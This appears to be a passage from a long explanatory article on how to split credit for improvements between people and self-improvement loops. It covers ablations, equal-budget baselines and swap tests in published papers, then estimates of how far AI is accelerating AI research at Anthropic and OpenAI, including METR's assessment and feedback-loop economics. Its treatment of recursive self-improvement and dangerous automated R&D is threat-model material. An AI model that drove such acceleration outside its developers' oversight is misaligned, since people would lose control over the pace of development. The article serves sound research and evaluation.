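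Contributions are also hard to separate when the loop rewrites what people gave it. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote short statements of values and inserted them into a coding agent's instructions at every iteration. When the agent could revise its own statement, the best-performing values got worse results and the worst-performing ones improved. By the end of the run, the statement is partly the person's work and partly the agent's. A Shapley calculation can credit the person for the original wording by comparing runs with and without it, but the revisions would count as part of the loop or the interaction.

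## Which methods do published papers use?

Papers on self-improvement loops usually ablate the loop, because it is their new contribution. They less often remove something people supplied, and few compare the loop with blind sampling on the same budget.

The table below shows this pattern in eight systems from 2025 and 2026. Each one changes programs, prompts or training code, and each has a paper that describes its controls in enough detail to classify them. Requiring this detail favours careful papers. At least two of them, on EvoRank and on Yang and Shi's prompt loop, were designed to measure when a loop works, so ordinary practice is probably weaker than the table suggests.

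Six of the eight systems appeared in earlier sections. *BONSAI* (Shastri, Eswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes the seventh, a loop that rewrites a "skill", which is a text document of instructions for an agent whose language model never changes. *Try Before You Evolve* (Huang, Feng and Wu, 2026) describes the eighth, a loop that rewrites the training code of a recommender system. This loop gives several proposed edits a short trial and fully trains only the most promising one.

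| System | Part of the loop removed or replaced | Human input removed or varied | Simple baseline at equal budget | Full runs | Separate test | Human input described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Evolution, evolving prompts | Background on the problem | Repeated edits of one program, on two problems | 3 per target in ablations | Score is the goal | Outside mathematicians suggested problems |
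| Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-modification, archive, choice of parent | – | – | 3 on Polyglot, 1 per main control on SWE-bench | Full Polyglot benchmark | Instructions for proposing changes |
| Hyperagents | Self-modification, archive | Instructions in the rival DGM | – | 5 | Yes | Instructions rewritten for the rival |
| EvoRank | Diagnostic feedback, search algorithm | Expert knowledge | Random search, in the first campaign | 3 | About 60,000 searches | Hints from a preliminary test |
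| BONSAI | Transfer of ideas between branches | Starting document, without the loop | Rival loops only | 1 | Used once | Starting document |
| Recommender loop (Huang and colleagues) | Choice of edit by short trial | – | Rival agents, in one setting | 1 per setting | Used for the final report | Evaluator, checks on edits |
| Mobile network programs | Evolution | Starting program | Best of 64 programs | 10 | Unseen conditions | Correction after the search |
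| Prompt loop (Yang and Shi) | Building on earlier versions | One added instruction | Restart each round | 10 | Yes | Instruction written after reading logs |

A dash means the paper's main comparisons don't include the method. None of the eight papers appears to report a bit count or a Shapley value.

The BONSAI paper comes closest to stating how much of the improvement came from people and how much from the loop. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, the agent solved 7.5% of test tasks without a skill document, 17.5% with a handwritten starting document, and 23.2% after the search rewrote it. That attributes 10.0 points to the person and 5.7 to the loop. On a question-answering benchmark, the starting document was a stub that added nothing, so the whole gain of about 6.5 points was attributed to the loop. The loop's share therefore rose from 36% to nearly all of the gain when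 people started it from a worse document. Both splits count the starting document's contribution before the loop's, and a search that started from a blank page would have shown how much that order matters.

### Counts from larger sets of papers

Yang and Shi audited 27 systems that evolve the settings or code of recommendation and ranking software. According to their summary in *Lineage Is Memory*, none compared its loop with an equal-budget random search or with restarts from the starting version, and none reported how much results varied between repeated runs on a protected test set.

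This result can't hold for every ranking system. EvoRank's first campaign included an equal-budget random search, and Patel and Patel tested all their runs on held-out data. Either EvoRank wasn't among the 27 or the audit applied a stricter standard.

In a broader census, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) searched for papers whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement. They found 90 that describe their own system as recursively self-improving and report an experiment on it.

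| Evidence reported | Papers out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Tested the final system on tasks that played no part in choosing it | 54 (60%) |
| Gave a rival method the same budget | 33 (37%) |
| Ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results | 20 (22%) |
| Ran a null control | 17 (19%) |

Most papers compare against a rival method, but only about four in ten of those give it a matching budget. A null control keeps the loop's budget but removes or randomises the information that guides its choices, for example by accepting changes at random. Chen and colleagues also count independent sampling from the same starting point as a null control, so by their figures at most 17 of the 90 papers ran best-of-n.

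The figures are approximate because a language model proposed most of the classifications. A human independently classified a random sample of 30 papers, and a third reader who settled the 177 disagreements sided with the human in 174 of them. The census probably overstates how often papers have a clean test of the final system, which was 41% in the human-checked sample, and understates how often they run a null control, which was 28%.

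The census has no category for input ablations. The closest is the null control, which can withhold the evaluator's guidance but leaves the prompt, starting program and search space in place. So we can't tell from the census how often researchers measure what those three inputs contributed.

The null control matters because a loop can accept changes when nothing is improving. Suppose no proposal is better than the starting program, and the loop accepts any that beats the best score so far. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the scores have independent random errors, the loop will accept about 4.2 of 99 proposals on average. AIDE² accepted seven of 99 under the same kind of rule, and chance alone would produce seven or more about 11% of the time. The AIDE² gains may still be real, but the number of accepted changes is only weak evidence of that.

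### Why controls are missing

Cost partly explains which methods papers use. A full run can involve training models or running an agent on hundreds of tasks, and 73% of the papers in the census report a single run or don't give the number of runs. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices, running the full system and each main control five times on SWE-bench would cost about $210,000.

But cost doesn't explain why researchers choose loop ablations, such as removing the archive, over input ablations, such as removing a hint. Each requires one more version of the experiment, so a team that can afford one can usually afford the other. Some loops are also cheap to run. One EvoRank run cost about ten dollars, yet Patel and Patel tested the removal of expert knowledge only in the campaign where the loop found almost nothing.

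Another reason is that many papers present a search method together with something it discovered, and a discovery often needs no control. For example, anyone can check that AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions is valid, regardless of who deserves the credit. One success is enough to establish the result, but a claim about the method also depends on the failures and on what a simpler method would have found. A paper can therefore be right about its discovery and contain little evidence about its loop.

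Loop ablations may also become harder to design. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that can revise nearly every part of its own search during a run, including how it picks parents, what it remembers and how it diagnoses problems. A mechanism that matters at the end may not have existed at the start, so it isn't obvious what a researcher should freeze. The evaluator and the number of attempts stay fixed, but a separate worker agent carries out each attempt, and runs with the same number of attempts can differ in spending.

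### Comparisons across different set-ups

Researchers sometimes compare scores from different conditions, which can distort how they divide credit for improvement between people and the loop. A likely example is in BONSAI's results for LiveMathematicianBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about mathematical statements. The test set has 57 questions, and BONSAI's score of 64.91% is exactly 37 correct answers. But the agent's scores without a document and with the starting document, 17.74% and 28.23%, don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 57. They match 22 and 35 out of 124.

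Shastri and colleagues state that every method used the same split of the questions. If the two baseline scores nevertheless came from a larger test set, the 47-point gain over the agent without a document is the difference between scores on different sets of questions. That gain accounts for about two thirds of the paper's headline result, an average improvement of 23 points across three benchmarks.

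Prompts cause a similar problem. Yang and Shi's loop trailed the rival system GEPA on Banking77 until they added their one sentence, which put the loop 0.192 ahead.

Tuning can also change which system scores higher. When Patel and Patel trained one of EvoRank's pipelines on the full dataset, it scored 0.4490, ahead of a conventional system at 0.4349. Both had settings tuned on a small sample. Retuning the conventional system on the full data raised its score to 0.4544 and put it ahead. Giving the evolved pipeline comparable settings then raised its score to 0.4619. The evolved pipeline led the first comparison partly because nobody had tuned the conventional system for the larger dataset.

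### Testing the improver

An ordinary before-and-after comparison can't establish a paper's claim that its loop became better at making improvements. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a system, A and B. Any improver adds 0.1 to the score when it works on A and 0.8 when it works on B. If the loop applies an early improver to A and a later one to B, the later one looks much better even though the two are equally good.

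The remedy is a swap test, in which the original and updated improvers start from the same version with the same budget. Of the 26 papers in the census that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 report a swap test. In one of these, on a system called MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. The loop's changes to the improver therefore accounted for 2.3 points of the gain from that starting version.

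Srikanth and colleagues used a swap test to compare the loop's work directly with its designers' work. They tested an agent discovered by AIDE² and Weco's human-engineered agent as improvers, running each three times from the same start. The two groups of runs finished at 0.780 and 0.782. The discovered agent had scored higher on research tasks, but it showed no sign in this test of being better at producing improvements. Three runs each can't rule out a modest difference in either direction, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

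The census may be slightly too strict about these tests. Chen and colleagues exclude the Hyperagents transfer experiment because it moved the task-solving part together with the modifier. But the experiment also included runs that moved only the modifier, which do isolate the improver and had a median gain of 0.62.

### What researchers recommend

Much of the advice is older than these systems. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) cites calls in 2024 for standard errors and for paired comparisons, which test two systems on the same tasks. The newer recommendations apply similar principles to loops:

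- Chen and colleagues match the evidence to the claim. A paper that credits a gain to the loop should include a baseline with an equal budget, and one that claims the loop is repeatable should include at least two full runs. Every paper should give the number of candidates tested, the cost and any repairs people made along the way.
- Yang and Shi ask for a version that restarts from the original each round, a version that receives no feedback, and separate token counts for writing and testing candidates. They registered their own hypotheses and decision rules before each batch of runs, which stops researchers from choosing the most flattering comparison afterwards.
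- Patel and Patel recommend building one candidate by hand before running a loop. If its gain isn't well above the noise in the evaluator (they required 2.5 times), the search space is probably not worth searching.

Recent papers only partly follow this advice. In the census, 41% of papers posted from September 2026 onwards gave a rival an equal budget, compared with 27% of earlier ones. The share that tested repeated runs rose from 15% to 25%. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

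*DualEvolve* (2026), a November paper on recommender systems, adopts these methods only in part. It gave every search system 12 hours and evaluated on the final test data only after the search. In the main comparison, however, each system searched once per setting, and the significance tests retrained the selected designs from three random starting points. These tests show whether a particular design is reliably better, but not whether the system would find an equally good one again. To check that, *DualEvolve* ran three full searches per system in three of the 16 settings. *RecRSI* (2026), another November paper, assesses the variation between searches in eight settings.

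None of these recommendations requires an input ablation in general. Equal budgets and null controls separate a loop's contribution from the effects of extra computing power and luck, but all versions can still share the same expert prompt. Chen and colleagues do want papers to report human repairs and to count human work in the total cost. They describe a robotics study in which people repaired the system about twice for every skill change that the loop accepted. Without that figure, a reader would probably credit the loop with keeping itself running. But it would take an input ablation to show what would have happened without the repairs.

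### What a loop ablation alone can support

If a paper reports only a loop ablation, a reader can conclude that the loop added the measured difference in that set-up, as long as the difference is larger than the variation between runs. The loop might add much less for someone with a worse prompt, as in the invented example.

The reader also can't assign the rest of the gain to the designers. Only an experiment that removes one of their inputs would show what the system loses without it.

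Most published ablations remove one mechanism rather than the whole loop, so they support a narrower conclusion. When the Darwin Gödel Machine ran with a fixed modifier, most of the gain remained. That remainder includes contributions from the archive, repeated attempts, the language model and everything people supplied, so it can't all be credited to the designers.

A missing input ablation also doesn't show that the hints caused the improvement. The published prompt can indicate how much they might have contributed. A prompt that only describes the task leaves less room for a human contribution than one that names the best known score and the right software library, as ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing prompt does. If the prompt and evaluator are published and a run costs about $20, anyone can test the hints' effect by deleting them and running the loop again.

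## How is credit split when the loop is a whole AI company?

An AI company that uses its current models to help build the next ones is running a self-improvement loop, and its staff and computers are among the designer inputs. No company can run an input ablation or a loop ablation on that loop, because it would need a second copy of itself that worked for a year without AI and a third that worked for a year without researchers.

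Companies sometimes lose an input by accident, but people work around the loss. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power used for Astra-class models in one type of training fell by a further 59% in the following week. Researchers gave more computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The effect of losing one model for a week is therefore weak evidence of how a company would do without any models for a year.

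Instead, companies estimate how much of the work AI does, or how much faster the work goes because of AI.

### The share of the work that AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

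Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The rise from 1% to 26% partly reflects how the scale works. A task counts towards the 26% only when it crosses from AL3 to AL4, so a modest improvement across many tasks just below AL4 can raise the figure a lot.

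According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. A model may overrate work done by models like itself. If Anthropic replaces the rating model, part of any later change in the index may come from the new rater.

AI's measured share also depends on how an index weights the mix of tasks. Suppose Claude takes over a task so completely that people stop spending time on it. An index that weights tasks by staff hours would then drop the task and show AI's share falling, while one that weights them by output would show it rising.

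Anthropic has also reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems. Like the names in Eurisko's MyCreator slots, this figure shows who wrote the code but not how much it mattered. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another Anthropic figure, that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If people wrote nearly all the code in 2024 and a fifth of it in 2026, the amount each engineer wrote personally rose by about 60%, because a fifth of eight is 1.6. That is odd if Claude was taking over their coding. More likely, much of the new code is work that nobody would have done by hand, or lines of code are a poor unit for comparing the two years.

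More computing power also raises these shares. A company that runs twice as many agents gets more AI-written code, even if its staff write as much as before.

### From share to speed

Suppose AI does 80% of the coding in no time, and coding is 30% of all the work. People still have to do the other 70% and a fifth of the coding:

0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.76

The work takes 76% as long as before, so it goes 1/0.76 ≈ 1.3 times as fast. The same 80% share gives very different results depending on how much of the work is coding:

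| Coding as a share of all work | Speed if AI does 80% of the coding | Speed if AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 70% | 2.3 times | 3.3 times |

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. The calculation also overstates the speed-up, because it leaves out the time people spend checking what AI writes. If reviewing takes a quarter as long as writing, the speed-up in the first row falls from 1.3 to 1.2. At Anthropic, human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

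The 26% figure has the same problem. If the work that Claude leads took no human time and everything else went on as before, the work overall would go 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also collaborates on most of the rest. If it doubled the speed of 90% of the work, the work overall would go 1.8 times as fast, and if its help saved no time, there would be no speed-up. All three outcomes are compatible with the published index.

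### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, or about three quarters of the total hours. But an hour of an agent's time may produce something a person would have finished in five minutes, or something nobody uses. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

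OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. Counting interventions isn't enough to split the credit, because some are trivial and others rescue the task. In Yang and Shi's experiment on Banking77, adding a single sentence more than doubled the loop's accuracy.

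These success rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. OpenAI grouped tasks by difficulty, so a shift towards harder tasks shouldn't distort the trend much. But researchers learn what agents are good at, and delegating more selectively would raise success rates even if the agents stayed the same. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, and it rose along with the use of coding agents. OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so the agents can't account for the whole increase. It expects overall progress to be slower than these figures might suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

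### Testing whether progress has doubled

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, contains a direct test of speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research.
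2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic measures the pace with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It publishes estimates in system cards, the documents that accompany its models. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That leaves open whether the speed-up has reached 2. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

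The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including unreleased models' scores, and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's score on its index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's broader estimate for capabilities was about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

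The two conditions need different evidence. Benchmark scores can show that progress has sped up, but not why. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR considers that percentage very uncertain.

Even if the 80% is exactly right, the factor by which AI multiplied the pace depends on which causes we credit first. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and four fifths of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7. If we credit the other causes first, they raise the pace to about 1.2, and AI multiplies it by 1.6. If we credit AI first, it multiplies the old pace by 1.7. Anthropic's test avoids this choice because it requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI.

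Doubling the rate of overall progress also requires research to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Suppose capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a given level of capability takes less compute to reach. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that compute grows 4 to 5 times a year and efficiency about 3 times. In natural logarithms, that is about 1.5 + 1.1 = 2.6 a year. To double the total to 5.2 while compute grows as before, efficiency would have to grow by 3.7 a year, about 3.4 times its old rate.

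METR acknowledges that progress during its baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the measured speed-up. Anthropic's policy calls for using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline. If that rate was 30% above METR's baseline, the speed-up would drop from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR also warns that the index could overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

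People can also speed up progress by inventing a new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Someone looking only at the benchmark curve could have wrongly credited the acceleration to AI doing research.

Outsiders can't retrace how METR ruled out such explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from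 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

### Asking the staff

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was twice the gain they had reported for an earlier model a few months before, and far more than the factor of 1.9 from the benchmarks.

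The two figures may conflict less than they seem to, because labour is only one input to research. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour also contributes a third of research effort, multiplying labour by 12 raises the total by a factor of 12<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 2.3.

Self-reports also tend to run high when AI changes the mix of tasks. Suppose an engineer's usual work took eight hours a day and takes six with AI. In the other two hours, she has an agent build charts and small tools that would have taken her 24 hours by hand. The day's output would have taken 32 hours without AI, so she reports being four times as productive. But her usual work is only about 1.3 times as fast, and she would never have spent three days on the charts and tools, so her real gain depends on how much they are worth.

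METR (2026) had already given little weight to a survey of Anthropic's employees when it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, because of the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers about productivity.

METR knew about the last problem from its own randomised trial, published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. Their later estimates were therefore too favourable by a factor of about 1.5, so a developer in their position who reported a 1.5-fold speed-up might have had none.

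The tools soon improved. In February 2026, METR reported early results from a second trial. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

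A randomised trial is the closest available substitute for rerunning a company's year without AI, but it gets harder to carry out as AI becomes more useful. It also measures individual tasks, so it can't capture a delay that appears elsewhere in the company, such as a queue for human review.

### How strong is the feedback?

Even a large speed-up from AI could happen only once. Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if each improvement in the models speeds up research enough to produce a bigger improvement next time. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, call this a self-sustaining acceleration because it would continue even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their model is a way to estimate what would happen in that case, since no company will stop increasing both to find out.

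In the model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three quantities, and acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each of the three is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, counting one ECI point as one unit. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

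No good measurement of that quantity exists, so Cunningham and colleagues worked out a rough ceiling. Staff reported a fourfold gain from AI in Anthropic's spring 2026 survey, while the gain in February 2025 was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's models improved by about 16 ECI points in between, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point (4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09). The researchers think fourfold is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough but seems to be growing.

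The comparison between 9% and 15% is less secure than it looks, because the threshold depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The paper also cites a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development counts:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain per ECI point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
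| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

In the second row, a 9% gain would be enough. The third row could apply if research spending has accelerated. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. But the 9% is a gain in staff productivity, used here as if it were a gain in total research effort. If labour contributes only a third of that effort, the total gain is about 3%, which is too low in all three rows.

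The loop could also weaken as it runs. Cunningham and colleagues list possible causes, including shortages of data or of compute for experiments. AI might also improve some algorithms quickly while others hold back the whole system. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, starting with the low-hanging ones. The robot might pick most of the apples without saving most of the picking time, because people could have reached those apples quickly too. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of bottlenecks big enough to stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding as well.

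In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists describe the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues list data that would reduce this uncertainty, starting with how much companies spend on researchers, experiments and running AI agents. They also suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute.

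An easier version is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both. Their answers and the current rate of progress would fill a four-cell table like the one for the engineer's advice and the overnight loop, and would show the interaction. The answers would still be self-reports, with the same weakness as the Slack polls.
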